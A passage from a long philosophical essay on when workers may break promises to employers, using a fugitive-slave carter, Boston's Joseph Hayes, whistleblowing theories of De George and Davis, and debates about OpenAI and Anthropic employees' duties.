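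Alexander gives a more troubling example. Suppose a threshold deontologist may kill an innocent person only to save a certain number of lives, and the number in danger is one short. It seems he could put one more person in danger, reach the threshold, and then save everyone in danger by killing the innocent person. Similarly, a carter who needed ten passengers and had nine could lure a free man within reach of the slave catchers, and then carry him off with the others. More realistically, an insider who thought the harm was not yet grave enough to reveal might withhold the evidence until it was.

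A defender can refuse to count any danger that the agent created in order to pass the threshold, but this extra rule needs its own justification, and it doesn't cover the insider, who created no danger and only waited. The problem does not arise in the escape case, because one person's freedom is enough to justify the breach. It is serious only for acts too grave for a single victim's claim to justify, and few breaches of an employment contract are that grave.

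### Small changes and small harms

A small change in the odds can also turn a forbidden act into a required one, which seems odd. The carter must keep his word at 55 per cent but may break it at 56. But his reasons are almost evenly balanced in both cases, so he does not make a terrible mistake if he misjudges the odds slightly.

There may also be cases in which the carter is permitted to break his promise but not required to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that thresholds can apply to a person's freedom to look after his own interests as well as to his duties. People may ordinarily spend their time and money on their own projects, but they may lose that freedom when the consequences of using it are awful enough. The carter faces a fine and prison under the 1850 law. His promise might give way when the net gain passes 50, but his interest in staying out of prison might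 not give way until it passes 200. He would then be free either to go or to stay at home if there were one person at the river, whose escape is worth 95, but he would have to go if there were ten.

Adding up harms is a harder problem. Suppose the merchant also gives short measure, and 10,000 customers lose 0.01 of a unit each. Their losses total 100 units, the same as one person's enslavement, so the inequality wrongly implies that the carter's breach is as easy to justify over short measure as over enslavement.

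One response is that harms to different people do not add up, because nobody suffers the total. The philosopher John Taurek questioned on these grounds whether the numbers should count. A serious objection is that five deaths would then be no worse than one, and there would be no reason to divert a runaway trolley from a track with five workers to a track with one. Many deontologists would therefore save the larger group, while others would toss a coin or hold a lottery weighted by numbers. They find the choice harder still when the harms differ in kind, as when one innocent death would spare a million people a headache. It seems most plausible to add up harms only when each is serious enough to be weighed against the harm on the other side, which would mean that no number of short measures equals a life in slavery.

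A worker whose employer slightly invades the privacy of millions must settle whether small harms to many people can be added together, because no single customer has lost enough to justify a serious breach. The carter does not face this question, since each passenger's claim is sufficient on its own.

### Graver breaches need graver harms

So far T has been a single number, the same for every duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this fixed threshold from a sliding scale, on which the threshold is higher for more serious wrongs. On a sliding scale, it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby.

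The escape case is a strong argument for the sliding scale, because a haulage contract should not be as hard to override as a ban on torture. Threshold deontologists usually discuss killing and torture, and usually set the threshold very high. If the same threshold, say a thousand lives, applied to every duty, the carter could not break his word for nine people, and Ross's man could not miss an appointment to prevent an accident.

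A sliding scale also helps to order the acts that count as breaking the contract. In the inequality, C includes the damage an act does, while T reflects how badly the act itself wrongs people, including how much deception it involves. A simple ranking would combine the two. Leaking a design may have a high C and a moderate T, while pretending to check code may have a low C and a higher T.

The threshold for openly declining a load is very low, because the merchant knows at once that he must find another driver and the carter has deceived nobody. There is no threshold for quitting an at-will job, since quitting breaks no promise. A researcher who breaks a non-disparagement agreement after resigning should not need a very grave harm to justify it, because she reveals no secrets and no longer takes the company's wages.

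Telling a regulator requires a graver harm to justify it, because confidential information leaves the company, though it goes to people who can check it and keep it from competitors. Publishing the same documents requires a still graver harm, because once they are public, nobody can limit who reads them or correct a mistake before it spreads.

Secretly withholding effort requires a graver harm because the worker must deceive people every day, many of whom have done nothing wrong. Sabotage requires the gravest harm because it puts other people in danger. A carter who loosens a wheel may cripple the next driver, and an engineer who damages a system may injure its users. Ross thought the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to do them good. For example, one should not steal from one person to give alms to another. By this standard, even borrowing the merchant's wagon needs more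 justification than refusing to drive it.

For example, refusing a load might require an expected net gain of at least 1, publishing the merchant's papers at least 20, and wrecking his warehouse at least 200. An expected net gain of 5 would then make it permissible to refuse the load but not to publish the papers. The order of these acts is easier to defend than the numbers, but it has exceptions. A programmer who sabotages a weapons system by adding one harmless error may do less wrong than an employee who publishes thousands of customers' private records.

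Critics think a sliding scale threatens to turn deontology into consequentialism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may give exactly the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that takes account of who does the wrong. A defender can accept much of this, because that form still differs greatly from plain consequentialism. Under such a theory, it can be wrong for the carter to deceive his employer even if doing so would stop two other carters from deceiving theirs. A plain consequentialist who thinks deception bad in itself would tell him to deceive his employer.

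### What a worker owes after a justified breach

A promise still matters when a stronger duty overrides it. Ross wrote that people who rightly break a promise feel "not indeed shame or repentance, but certainly compunction", and recognise that they should somehow make it up to the other party.

The worker should first choose the least damaging means that will work. Even if a more drastic act passes its own threshold, its extra benefit over the milder one must justify its extra harm. Suppose that going to an honest magistrate would give a 90 per cent chance of freeing the captive, and taking the wagon would raise the chance to 95. Taking the wagon then adds only 5 units of good, compared with 95 if there were no magistrate. Under the 1850 law the carter had no such magistrate, so he could count the whole benefit of taking the wagon. An AI researcher who could stop a dangerous release by raising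 it with the board can't count the whole benefit of publishing the company's files. If she does publish, she should leave out customers' data and any designs unrelated to the danger.

She should also give notice when she can do so without defeating the purpose. A carter who objects to hauling the barrels can tell the merchant before the season's busiest week. But if he is helping people escape, telling the merchant beforehand would prevent the escape, so he owes an explanation only once his passengers are safe.

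He should accept some loss himself. He has no claim to wages for the hours he spent driving to the river, and he should not make money from the breach by selling the merchant's papers or taking a reward from a competitor. Giving something up also helps him check his own motives, since a breach that profits him deserves more suspicion. This does not mean he must accept whatever penalty the law imposes. The fine for helping a fugitive was part of the wrong he was resisting, and he may fight it in court, as Van Zandt fought his.

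Third parties have the clearest claim to compensation. A farmer waiting for seed from the same wagon may lose a week of planting, and the merchant may dismiss a stable hand he wrongly blames for letting the horses out. Neither of them profits from slavery. The carter should get the seed delivered as soon as he can and clear the stable hand's name, even if he has to admit what he did. Doing so also limits the damage if he has misjudged the merchant, which matters if nobody can be certain that breaking a particular promise is right.

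It is less clear what the carter owes the merchant, who lost income from slavery. Even if the promise was binding, the debt can be small. The carter might return the wagon, pay for a broken axle and give up the day's wages, without compensating the merchant for lost profit on barrels that should never have reached the estate. He might even give the money to his passengers, reasoning that the merchant owes them far more.

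## The view that one should keep the agreement or leave

On a stricter view, the carter would not have to weigh most of these considerations. A worker who can no longer do his job in good conscience should resign openly, and until then he should do what he promised. He may openly refuse a task and accept the consequences, but he may not draw wages while secretly working against his employer. Someone can hold this view without liking the employer. One of its firmest defenders in the recent debate about OpenAI has protested outside the company's offices.

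### Promises between people who disagree

Promises are most useful between people who have different aims. Friends who want the same thing will usually help each other without promising anything. But a pacifist who rents a flat from an arms dealer needs to know the dealer won't lock him out, and the dealer needs to know the rent will arrive. If strong moral disapproval released people from their agreements, neither could rely on the other, and they would be wise not to deal at all.

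Fairly few betrayals are enough to do this damage. Suppose an employer gains 10 from a worker who keeps the agreement and loses 90 from one who secretly turns against it. If q is the chance of betrayal, hiring is worthwhile only when

(1 − q) × 10 > q × 90

which means that q must be below 10 per cent. An employer who thinks that one applicant in eight would turn on him will hire none of them, or will hire them and watch them all. Either way, the seven who would have kept their word pay for the one who would not. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever a betrayal costs much more than an honest worker earns for the employer.

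A commenter on *OpenAI employees* argued that good intentions are a poor substitute for keeping one's word. The commenter distinguished benevolence, which means wanting to do good and doing it, from trustworthiness, which means dealing fairly with people even when benevolence does not require it. Strangers cannot easily check whether someone cares about humanity, but they can check whether he keeps promises to people he dislikes or doesn't much care about. On this account, how he treats them is good evidence of how he would treat anyone else. The commenter added that someone who cannot keep a commitment should wind it down and compensate the other party.

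The argument also applies to people with very different convictions. If staff may work secretly against an employer they consider evil, then an engineer who believes that safety testing keeps cures from dying patients may secretly undermine the testers. One critic of the post accepted that sabotaging a company could sometimes be right, but thought that considering someone unethical was far too low a bar for sabotaging them, and that a society where people behaved this way would be deeply dysfunctional.

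The trust argument is weaker the more widely people agree that what the employer did was wrong, and the more easily they can see that it happened. If the carter broke his word only because his employer was profiting from slavery, a cheese merchant who hires him next season has no reason to expect the same treatment. But well-informed people disagree about whether AI companies are making a catastrophe more or less likely, so an employee who secretly acts on her own answer gives many more future partners a reason to wonder whether she will one day reach a similar conclusion about them.

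### A police captain's resignation

Joseph K. Hayes, a captain in the Boston police, resigned on 2 June 1854 rather than help return Anthony Burns, who had escaped from Virginia, to slavery. According to the National Park Service's *Joseph K. Hayes*, the city had made him a captain only days before Burns's arrest. His views were publicly known. He was superintendent of Tremont Temple, a church where abolitionists met, and he had let the Boston Vigilance Committee, which opposed the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, print his name and address on a public notice. In 1851 he was arrested over the rescue of Shadrach Minkins but was not convicted.

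The mayor first told his policemen not to help the federal marshal, but later committed both the police and the militia to helping him, according to Famous Trials' *The Surrender of Anthony Burns*. On the day of the surrender, Hayes received orders that if his men could not hold back the crowd, they were to fall away to either side as a signal for the soldiers to fire without warning. Hayes thought these orders broke the state's laws protecting personal liberty. He wrote to the mayor that obeying "would implicate me in the execution of that infamous Fugitive Slave Bill", and resigned immediately, at eleven o'clock.

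The resignation itself is well attested. The Liberator Files' *June 9, 1854* records that the abolitionist newspaper *The Liberator* printed it a week later. The details of the orders are less well attested. They come from Charles Emery Stevens's 1856 history of the case, online at Documenting the American South, in which Stevens wrote that he had relied chiefly on Hayes for what Hayes had witnessed. By then abolitionists had been treating Hayes as a hero for two years.

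Hayes is a good example of the keep-or-leave view in most respects. He could not do his job without helping to enslave a man, so he resigned in writing and said why. Resigning also ended his part in the wrong, because he objected to something he was about to do himself. He gave the mayor no notice, but he clearly did not owe the city another two weeks' work.

Hayes's conduct before he resigned fits this view less well. Stevens reports that Hayes told his men he would help the rescuers if a rescue was attempted and looked likely to fail. He was still a serving captain, and he was saying he would work against his orders when they mattered most. He was at least open about it with the men he commanded. A strict defender of keeping one's word would have to say that he should have resigned that day.

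The resignation did not help Burns. The Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth describes artillery companies, militia and police escorting Burns from the courthouse past large crowds chanting "shame". By leaving, Hayes also gave up the position from which he had said he would help a rescue. The departure of one captain did not make the city's task much harder, though a mass resignation might have, and a Boston minister, James Freeman Clarke, hoped that all policemen would follow Hayes's example.

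Hayes lost less by leaving than he might have. He soon went back to work at Tremont Temple, where abolitionists held an event in his honour and gave him money, a gold watch and a silver tray. A speaker there praised him as a poor man who could not be bought. But a poor man without an abolitionist church to employ him would have risked much more by leaving.

### The quarrel over OpenAI's staff

*OpenAI employees* replied to people who thought that staff were morally obliged to quit, and argued that this asked more of them than slacking off would. One critic answered that it should take far less to justify quitting than to justify staying and dishonourably trying to damage the company. The critic who had protested outside OpenAI said that the post's worst fault was treating the loss of a job as more serious than giving up on being an honourable person.

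Another critic conceded that workers with no honourable way out would face a hard choice between doing good and being trustworthy. But OpenAI's staff did not face that choice, because they were employed at will and could leave.

The post contains a good argument for the critics. Its author told staff not to worry about being fired, because anyone with OpenAI on their CV could find another job during an AI boom. If so, they need not worry much about resigning either. He also pointed out that they could blame mistakes on colleagues who had recently quit. That would wrong people who had chosen the honest option of leaving, whether or not OpenAI's leaders had acted in bad faith first.

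A defender of the post gave a better reason to stay: an employee might become a whistleblower or gain enough influence to change the company. But this is a reason to do good work, since colleagues rarely defer to someone known for carelessness. Dishonesty would also weaken any later warning. A commenter on *A Dissent on Honesty*, a LessWrong essay, observed that the truth about AI risk is already hard to believe, and that a known liar will struggle to spread it. If an engineer reports a danger after months of pretending to check code, the company can easily dismiss her report by pointing to her record.

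Other commenters argued about the consequences of slacking off. One predicted that only some staff would do it, which would make OpenAI's systems less safe without slowing their development. Another feared that weakening OpenAI would let Google DeepMind or xAI win the race to build superintelligence, and trusted those companies no more than OpenAI. Someone replied that the race would still take longer, as a footrace would if two of the three fastest runners were barred. But resignations also weaken a company, so a person who wants to slow OpenAI down can do so by leaving rather than by secretly slacking off.

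Fear of who would replace them can be a reason for employees to stay and work properly. A commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?* put the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 50 per cent, and still advised sympathetic staff not to quit. The commenter argued that their replacements would probably be almost as good at the research and care far less about the danger, and that staff who stayed might one day persuade their bosses to pause. The point about replacements being almost as good would excuse almost anybody, since another carter would have hauled the barrels and other policemen did escort Burns. It justifies staying only if the person who stays will do something that the replacement would not.

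One of the strictest critics believed that OpenAI was evil and destructive, and still said there was "no chance whatsoever" of turning against it after joining in good faith. The critic argued that anyone dealing with a person who had turned on an employer would have to wonder whether they would be next, even after years of fair treatment. The critic also worried about the effect on one's own character. Someone who has done this once knows that it is possible, and may hold back from every later commitment in case they change their mind again.

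Yet this critic made an exception if the fate of the world were at stake, "with much higher confidence than this". If the critic had only multiplied the harm by its probability, they would have had to allow a breach at very low odds. About eight billion people are alive, so even a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, far more than anyone could require before an employee may break a contract. Requiring confidence as well is sensible because people who persuade themselves that everything depends on them are often mistaken, and the size of the harm they imagine makes them less willing to check.

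### Doing only what the contract requires

The commenter Lorxus complained that the critics seemed never to have heard of work-to-rule. Another commenter asked whether Lorxus thought that anyone who had heard of it would endorse the post's advice. The question is fair because someone can accept working less without accepting the pretence.

Nobody owes an employer the greatest possible output. One defender of the post asked whether a brilliant engineer acts dishonourably by accepting a promotion to manager, a role in which he will be less effective. Surely he doesn't, since the company chose to promote him and can see how he performs. Similarly, if an engineer stops working in the evenings, her manager can see how much work he now gets for her wages and decide whether to renegotiate her terms or dismiss her. But if she says that she has checked a piece of code when she hasn't, she takes that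 decision away from him, and both he and the people who use the product will rely on a check that never happened.

A useful test is whether the worker could truthfully answer a direct question about what she is doing and still carry out her plan. Staff who work to rule as an open protest could, but an engineer who pretends to review code could not, because her plan depends on deceiving her employer.

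The test is harder to apply to someone who says nothing false but lets her manager believe that she is as keen as ever. Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, argued that we have good reason to condemn lying most strongly, bullshit (roughly, talking without regard for whether what one says is true) less strongly, and misleading least. The three damage a speaker's credibility in different ways. If a worker only misleads her manager, the manager can still trust her answer to a direct question, whereas a lie makes that answer worthless too.

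The strict critic had defended a different ranking that same week, in a post listed as *Following the oath of Bene Gesserit Truthsayers won’t get you lie-detection powers*. The critic thought it would be less bad to join OpenAI intending to do a poor job than to join in good faith and later turn against it, although even the first was a close and doubtful call. The critic reasoned that an infiltrator always knows he is pretending, just as an outright liar knows which of his statements are false. People may be able to trust such a liar later if he starts to take honesty seriously. Someone who habitually mixes truth and falsehood may lose track of the difference, so even his sincere promises are unreliable.

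This warning about self-deception is reasonable, but it makes the infiltrator look better than he is. He lies to the people who hire him from the first day, and his awareness of the lie does not help them. Webber's ordering is the better guide to what a worker owes her employer, because it starts from what the listener can rely on. The critic's ordering may better predict what will happen to her, since after two years of half-sincere enthusiasm in meetings she may no longer know whether she objects to the company.

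Both rankings count against pretending to review code, but they are less clear about quietly doing the minimum. The commenter who defended work-to-rule thought workers should also be free to slow a company down in other ways, as long as they tell no outright lies. That goes too far if it lets workers deliberately obstruct a project as much as they like while appearing to cooperate. A worker who does this intending to wreck the project deceives her colleagues about something they plainly depend on, even if everything she says is true.

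Work-to-rule also suits some jobs better than others. A docker with a list of duties can stop when he has finished them, but a researcher's contract may require her best efforts, in which case doing the bare minimum is a breach. If her job is to find dangerous faults, her protest may harm users before it harms the company. One commenter described deliberately underperforming on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as among the worst things anyone could do. A safety researcher who objects to her employer should therefore refuse openly or leave rather than do the work badly, and secret sabotage is even harder to defend.

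An employee can also stay and object openly. In March 2026 Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on his blog, Windows on Theory, that he would prefer AI companies to focus on purely beneficial uses such as science, health care and education, though he said he was not speaking for OpenAI. His managers could read this and know where he stood, and they could argue with him or ask him to leave. A junior engineer may not be able to object many times before she loses her job, but if the company dismisses her for openly refusing a task, she has at least not deceived anyone.

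### What leaving cannot do

The keep-or-leave view is weak in the escape case, because giving notice frees nobody. Resigning let Hayes refuse an order to help with a wrong, but the carter would lose his chance to undo a wrong if he gave back the wagon and left.

A defender of the view can suggest that the carter resign first and rescue the people afterwards. If he could return the wagon at dusk, borrow a neighbour's and be back at the river by midnight, he would free the same people without using the merchant's property or wages, and that would be better. But if no other wagon is within reach, or if resigning so abruptly would make the merchant suspicious, the defender must either tell the carter to leave them on the bank or allow an exception. Hardly anyone would tell him to leave them.

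Someone can allow the exception and still hold the view. The leading case for strict honesty in this debate is *Meta-Honesty*, an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about a code of never saying anything literally false. One advantage of such a code is that people who visibly keep it are easier to believe. But the strict critic, who admired the essay, agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody can defend the code in every case, and gave hiding Jews from the Nazis as an example. Lying to a slave catcher is the same kind of case.

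The critic had also ruled out turning all one's future efforts against an employer, which goes much further than the carter's journey. The carter deceives the merchant for one night to free particular people, and he can explain himself once they are safe. An employee who secretly works for years to weaken a company from inside may never be able to say that she has achieved her aim. Someone can therefore approve of the carter and still think that the employee should resign.

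The view also assumes that leaving is possible. The sailor who learns in mid-ocean that there are captives below deck cannot leave until the ship reaches port. A foreign engineer who quits may lose her right to stay in the country, and a parent who quits may lose a sick child's medical insurance. Senior researchers may have plenty of savings, as commenters on *OpenAI employees* assumed of anyone working on advanced AI, but cleaners and contractors who label data by the hour probably do not.

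Someone who cannot afford to leave has a good excuse for staying, but that alone does not excuse deceit. She can still ask for other work or openly refuse the worst tasks. If she would lose her job for refusing, she is close to the position that the critic called difficult, in which there is no honourable way out. The graver the wrong she is asked to help with, the more hardship she should be prepared to accept to avoid taking part. For example, even a poor carter's need for wages would not justify continuing to haul captives to market.

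Departures may also leave a company with fewer people willing to object. When OpenAI's chief scientist left in 2024, a commenter on *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI* counted seven departures of safety-focused people since the previous year's board dispute, and worried that many of those who could have raised concerns at a critical moment were now gone. People who leave can make up for this by telling outsiders what they know.

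### Leaving under a promise of silence

Employees who resign rather than break an agreement may still not be free to speak, because the company can ask them to sign another as they leave. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, William Saunders, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, answered "no comment" when asked why he had resigned. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up shares worth 85 per cent of his family's net worth to avoid signing a non-disparagement agreement. Anyone who intends to keep her word should think especially hard before signing such an agreement, because she cannot get out of it by resigning.

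A dispute about Anthropic in mid-2024 shows how awkward these promises can be. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to promise never to criticise it and never to reveal that promise. He said he was confident of this because of private information he could not share. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been unclear on this point. Habryka objected that the agreements he had seen clearly forbade any mention of the non-disparagement terms.

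A former employee who left in mid-2022 supported Habryka on that point. His own agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence, though the company had since released him from it. He thought McCandlish might not have known, and that Anthropic had not behaved all that badly. McCandlish then confirmed that everyone was free to say they had signed, whatever the earlier terms.

Someone who takes promises seriously may still worry about Habryka's source. If the source had signed an agreement, they had probably broken a promise of secrecy, however little the secrecy deserved protection, though someone who had refused to sign would have made no such promise. A defender of the source can reply that Anthropic gave up the secrecy once the agreements became known. Anthropic said it had begun removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements on 1 June, but another commenter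 complained that the company had said nothing publicly until Habryka's post.

The release does not undo an earlier breach. But it suggests that Anthropic did not think it could defend the secrecy in public, and McCandlish himself said that the routine use of non-disparagement agreements conflicted with the company's mission. This is good evidence that the source did Anthropic no serious wrong. It is not proof, because companies under public pressure sometimes give up things they were entitled to keep.

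The former employee acted in line with the keep-or-leave view. He left, kept his promise for about two years, and spoke when the company released him. But the company released him only after Habryka had made the matter public. If everyone who knew about these agreements had been equally discreet, people outside the company would not have known to ask about them.

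## The view that insiders may have a duty to speak

Some philosophers think that an insider who learns of a serious wrong or danger may have a duty to reveal it, even if she has promised not to. The business ethicist Richard De George bases this duty on the harm she could prevent, and the philosopher Michael Davis bases it on her own part in the wrong. Philosophers who hold this view would ask what entitled everyone else who knew about Anthropic's secret agreements to keep quiet, rather than what entitled Habryka's source to reveal them.

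### A duty to prevent harm

De George worked out his conditions while writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and burn when another vehicle hit it from behind. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes him as permitting engineers and other workers to go public about the safety of a product on three conditions:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The workers have told their superiors about their concerns.
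3. If their immediate superiors do nothing satisfactory, the workers have tried every channel inside the company, including the board of directors.

Going public becomes a duty if two more conditions hold:

4. The worker has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that he is right and the company is wrong.
5. There is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

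According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, De George thinks the duty to prevent harm can outweigh an employee's loyalty to the firm if the harm is great enough. He considers speaking a duty only if it has a good chance of success, because whistleblowers often suffer for it. Tyler Shultz, who worked for the blood-testing company Theranos, told a state regulator that the firm was deceiving people about its products. Theranos's lawyers then hounded him and his family, which cost them hundreds of thousands of dollars. Employees have no duty to make a sacrifice like that for a disclosure that will probably achieve nothing.

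Oddly, De George permits a worker to go public without convincing evidence. His harm condition is about what the product will actually do, so an engineer who thinks it is dangerous may go public only if she is right, whether she is relying on a hunch or on careful measurements. But when she is deciding what to do, she can only judge how good her evidence is, so in practice the quality of that evidence has to matter for permission as well as for duty.

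The demand to try every internal channel, as Lee quotes it, is also too strict. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required*, a page from a course for engineers, requires the worker to use only as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. Experts whose views EBSCO summarises make exceptions if someone is in immediate danger or if a warning would let the employer hide the evidence. The escape case needs a similar exception, because warning the merchant would prevent the escape.

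### Davis's three paradoxes

Davis (1996) argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that this standard theory does not fit the people it is meant to describe. He found three mismatches, which philosophers call the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure.

The paradox of burden arises because the theory treats the whistleblower as a passer-by who should help if helping is not too burdensome. Whistleblowing is usually a heavy burden, so the theory would hardly ever require it, even though many whistleblowers believe that they had no decent alternative. Whistleblowers also differ from passers-by because, as Davis wrote in a passage quoted in Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing*, they are generally "deeply involved in the activity they reveal".

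The paradox of missing harm is that many whistleblowers reveal wrongs that injure nobody in particular. NSPE's *Whistleblowing*, a ruling by the ethics board of an American engineering society, concerns an engineer who complained about unsatisfactory plans and unjustified spending of public money on defence work. Nobody alleged a danger to health or safety. The board thought that dismissing the case for that reason would be too narrow, but it concluded that the engineer had a right, rather than a duty, to keep pressing his complaint.

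The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they reveal. Davis's main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets. In January 1986 he warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working, and his managers overruled him. *Challenger* broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board. Boisjoly is famous for testifying to the presidential commission, which he did too late to save the crew.

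De George has reasonable replies to all three. He can say that whistleblowers who ruin themselves do more than their duty, even if they felt they had no choice. He can count wasted public money as a harm, or follow George Brenkert, another business ethicist, who bases the duty on preventing wrongdoing. Boisjoly's evidence could still protect the next crew, because NASA intended to fly the shuttle again. Some philosophers would add that disclosure is justified whenever it increases people's autonomy. For example, an astronaut who knows about the seals can refuse to fly even if NASA changes nothing.

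The paradox of burden is still a good objection, because people must usually give up more to stop doing wrong than to help a stranger. A driver may pass a stranded motorist if stopping would cost her the job she is driving to. If her own truck has been spilling oil on the road behind her, she must stop. Davis thinks that whistleblowers are more like the driver of the truck. On his account, an employee must reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone suited to act for the public, when:

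1. What she would reveal comes from her work for an organisation.
2. She is a voluntary member of it.
3. She believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing serious moral wrong.
4. She believes that her work will contribute to the wrong if she does not publicly reveal what she knows.
5. She is justified in both beliefs.
6. Both beliefs are true.

The insider does not have to expect success, show that anyone will be injured, or go to the board first. This view fits Boisjoly's case if his company was giving a misleading account of the accident, since his silence would have helped the company maintain it.

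Davis's theory also has a gap, because it covers only people who still belong to the organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this implies neither Edward Snowden nor Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, was a whistleblower, which many people find hard to accept. According to the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada's *The Sound of Silence*, the definition that researchers use most includes former members. The restriction would also let an engineer escape her duty by resigning the day before she had to speak. It seems better to say the duty lasts as long as her work continues to serve the wrong. If a company still sends customers a safety report with her name on it, she still has a part in what it does, even after resigning.

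### How complicit an employee is

If the duty to speak comes from complicity, it matters how complicit someone is, which is hard to judge in a large organisation. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, asks whether one shopper's purchase contributes at all to what a factory farm does. Most employees of a company with thousands of staff could similarly ask whether their own work contributes to what the company does.

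Christopher Kutz answered in *Complicity* (2000) that a person can be accountable without making any difference. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part. Once the firestorm had started, no single crew's bombs changed the outcome much, so if people were responsible only for their individual effects, almost nobody would be responsible. Kutz holds people accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it. On his view, it is no excuse that another carter would have hauled the barrels.

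Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin gave more weight to what a person's contribution does. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) they considered how bad the wrong is, how much the contribution matters to it, how responsible the contributor is, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A contribution matters most if the wrong could not happen without it, but it also counts if it might have turned out to be necessary. In outline, their measure of blame is

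blame = R × (B × C + S)

B is how bad the wrong is, and C is how large and how necessary the contribution is. R is how responsible the contributor is, which depends on whether she acts freely and knows what she is contributing to. S is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Someone who neither knew nor could have known what she was helping with has an R of zero and is not to blame.

Suppose an AI company's tests show that its new model is seriously dangerous, but its executives plan to release it and tell regulators the tests found nothing. A capabilities researcher made the model more powerful and wants it released anyway. A safety researcher ran the tests and opposes the release, but the company will cite her team's work as proof that it takes care. An office manager books rooms and orders lunches, and has heard rumours. Let B be 100. The other figures are also invented.

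| Employee | R | C | S | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researcher | 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 | 24 |
| Safety researcher | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 18 |
| Office manager | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 |

The capabilities researcher is the most complicit only because he shares the executives' purpose. If he opposed the release, his score would fall to 16, below the safety researcher's. Her good reputation is part of what she contributes, because a false assurance is more convincing if a respected safety team appears to stand behind it. This helps explain why she would score higher than he does, which may seem unfair since she has done more than anyone to find the danger.

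She also has the clearest duty to speak. If she tells the regulator what the tests found, her work stops supporting the lie. The capabilities researcher's work stays in the model whatever he says, so speaking ends his part in the wrong only if it stops the release. Davis's conditions still apply to him, but he may also have a duty that disclosure can't fulfill, such as refusing to work on the next version.

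The two theories differ most about the office manager. On Davis's theory, she is barely complicit. But suppose she finds the test results and takes them to her superiors and then to the board, and nobody acts. She now has documents that would convince an impartial observer, and the regulator can stop the model's release. On De George's theory, she must give the regulator the documents, even though her work contributed very little to the model. That seems right, because a duty to rescue does not depend on having helped to cause the danger. Complicity can add to an insider's duty and increase the sacrifice she should be willing to make, but an insider who is not complicit can still have a duty to speak.

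The scores do not determine what anyone should do, either. Lepora and Goodin argued that an aid worker who helps refugees in camps run by killers can be complicit and still be right to stay, if leaving would abandon people who need her. A safety researcher might similarly stay another month to finish a test that nobody else would run, though she would need to judge honestly whether anyone will act on the result.

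### A surgeon and a shipping clerk

Alexander Falconbridge sailed as a surgeon on four slaving voyages in the 1780s. A slave ship's surgeon examined captives before the captain bought them and tried to keep them alive until they were resold, so he was closely involved in the trade. After leaving it, Falconbridge met Thomas Clarkson, who was collecting evidence for the British abolitionists. In 1788 Falconbridge published *An Account of the Slave Trade on the Coast of Africa*. He described rooms below deck so hot that he could bear them only briefly, and a floor covered in blood and mucus during an outbreak of dysentery. He later gave evidence to a House of Commons committee.

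A ship's surgeon signed on for a voyage, and Falconbridge had finished all four of his. The usual accounts of his life mention no promise of secrecy, so he may not have broken any agreement. Under Davis's conditions he had no duty to speak, because he had already left. More plausibly, those voyages gave him a stronger reason to testify than a Bristol shopkeeper had to sign a petition. Ross's duty to repair the wrongs one has done explains this better than a duty to avoid future complicity.

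Falconbridge's case also shows that De George asks for too much when he requires strong evidence of success. Parliament did not abolish the British slave trade until 1807, years after Falconbridge died, and he was one of many witnesses. Suppose ten insiders together have a 60 per cent chance of ending a wrong, and each contributes 6 percentage points. No one's testimony is likely to succeed on its own, so De George's condition excuses all ten, and the wrong continues. A better test would be whether the witness adds enough to a collective effort to justify his sacrifice.

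E. D. Morel was a clerk at Elder Dempster, a Liverpool shipping line that carried cargo between Antwerp and the Congo Free State, the personal colony of King Leopold II of Belgium. At the end of the 1890s he noticed that ships were bringing back large amounts of rubber and ivory but taking out mostly guns and ammunition, with few goods that could have paid for the cargo. The colony's published trade figures also did not match the company's records. He concluded that soldiers were forcing people in the Congo to collect the rubber.

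Morel attacked the system in unsigned articles in 1900. For some months he drew Elder Dempster's wages while writing against one of its most important clients. He resigned in 1901 and helped to found the Congo Reform Association in 1904. Leopold gave up the colony to the Belgian state in 1908. It is not clear what Morel had promised Elder Dempster, but a clerk who handled a client's shipping records must have known that the firm expected discretion. A strict defender of keeping one's word would say that he should have resigned before he wrote anything. His campaign after resigning was far longer and more influential than the unsigned articles, so resigning first would probably not have done the people of the Congo much harm.

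Morel inferred from office records, which other clerks could also read, that people in the Congo were working at gunpoint. No document stated this, and he could have been wrong if, for example, payment was reaching the Congo by another route. But other people could check his conclusion, and in 1904 a report by the British consul Roger Casement confirmed much of it. An AI researcher who infers a danger from internal test results starts in a similar position. Her case for speaking is stronger if she can show the results to someone able to check them.

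### Whether loyalty stands in the way

De George assumes that whistleblowing needs a justification because employees owe their firms loyalty. Ronald Duska argued that they owe no such loyalty. In his view, people owe loyalty to those with whom they share mutual sacrifice, such as family and friends, whereas a company exists to make money and trades wages for labour. If he is right, an employee who reports her employer is not being disloyal, and it is a mistake to ask her to justify reporting it.

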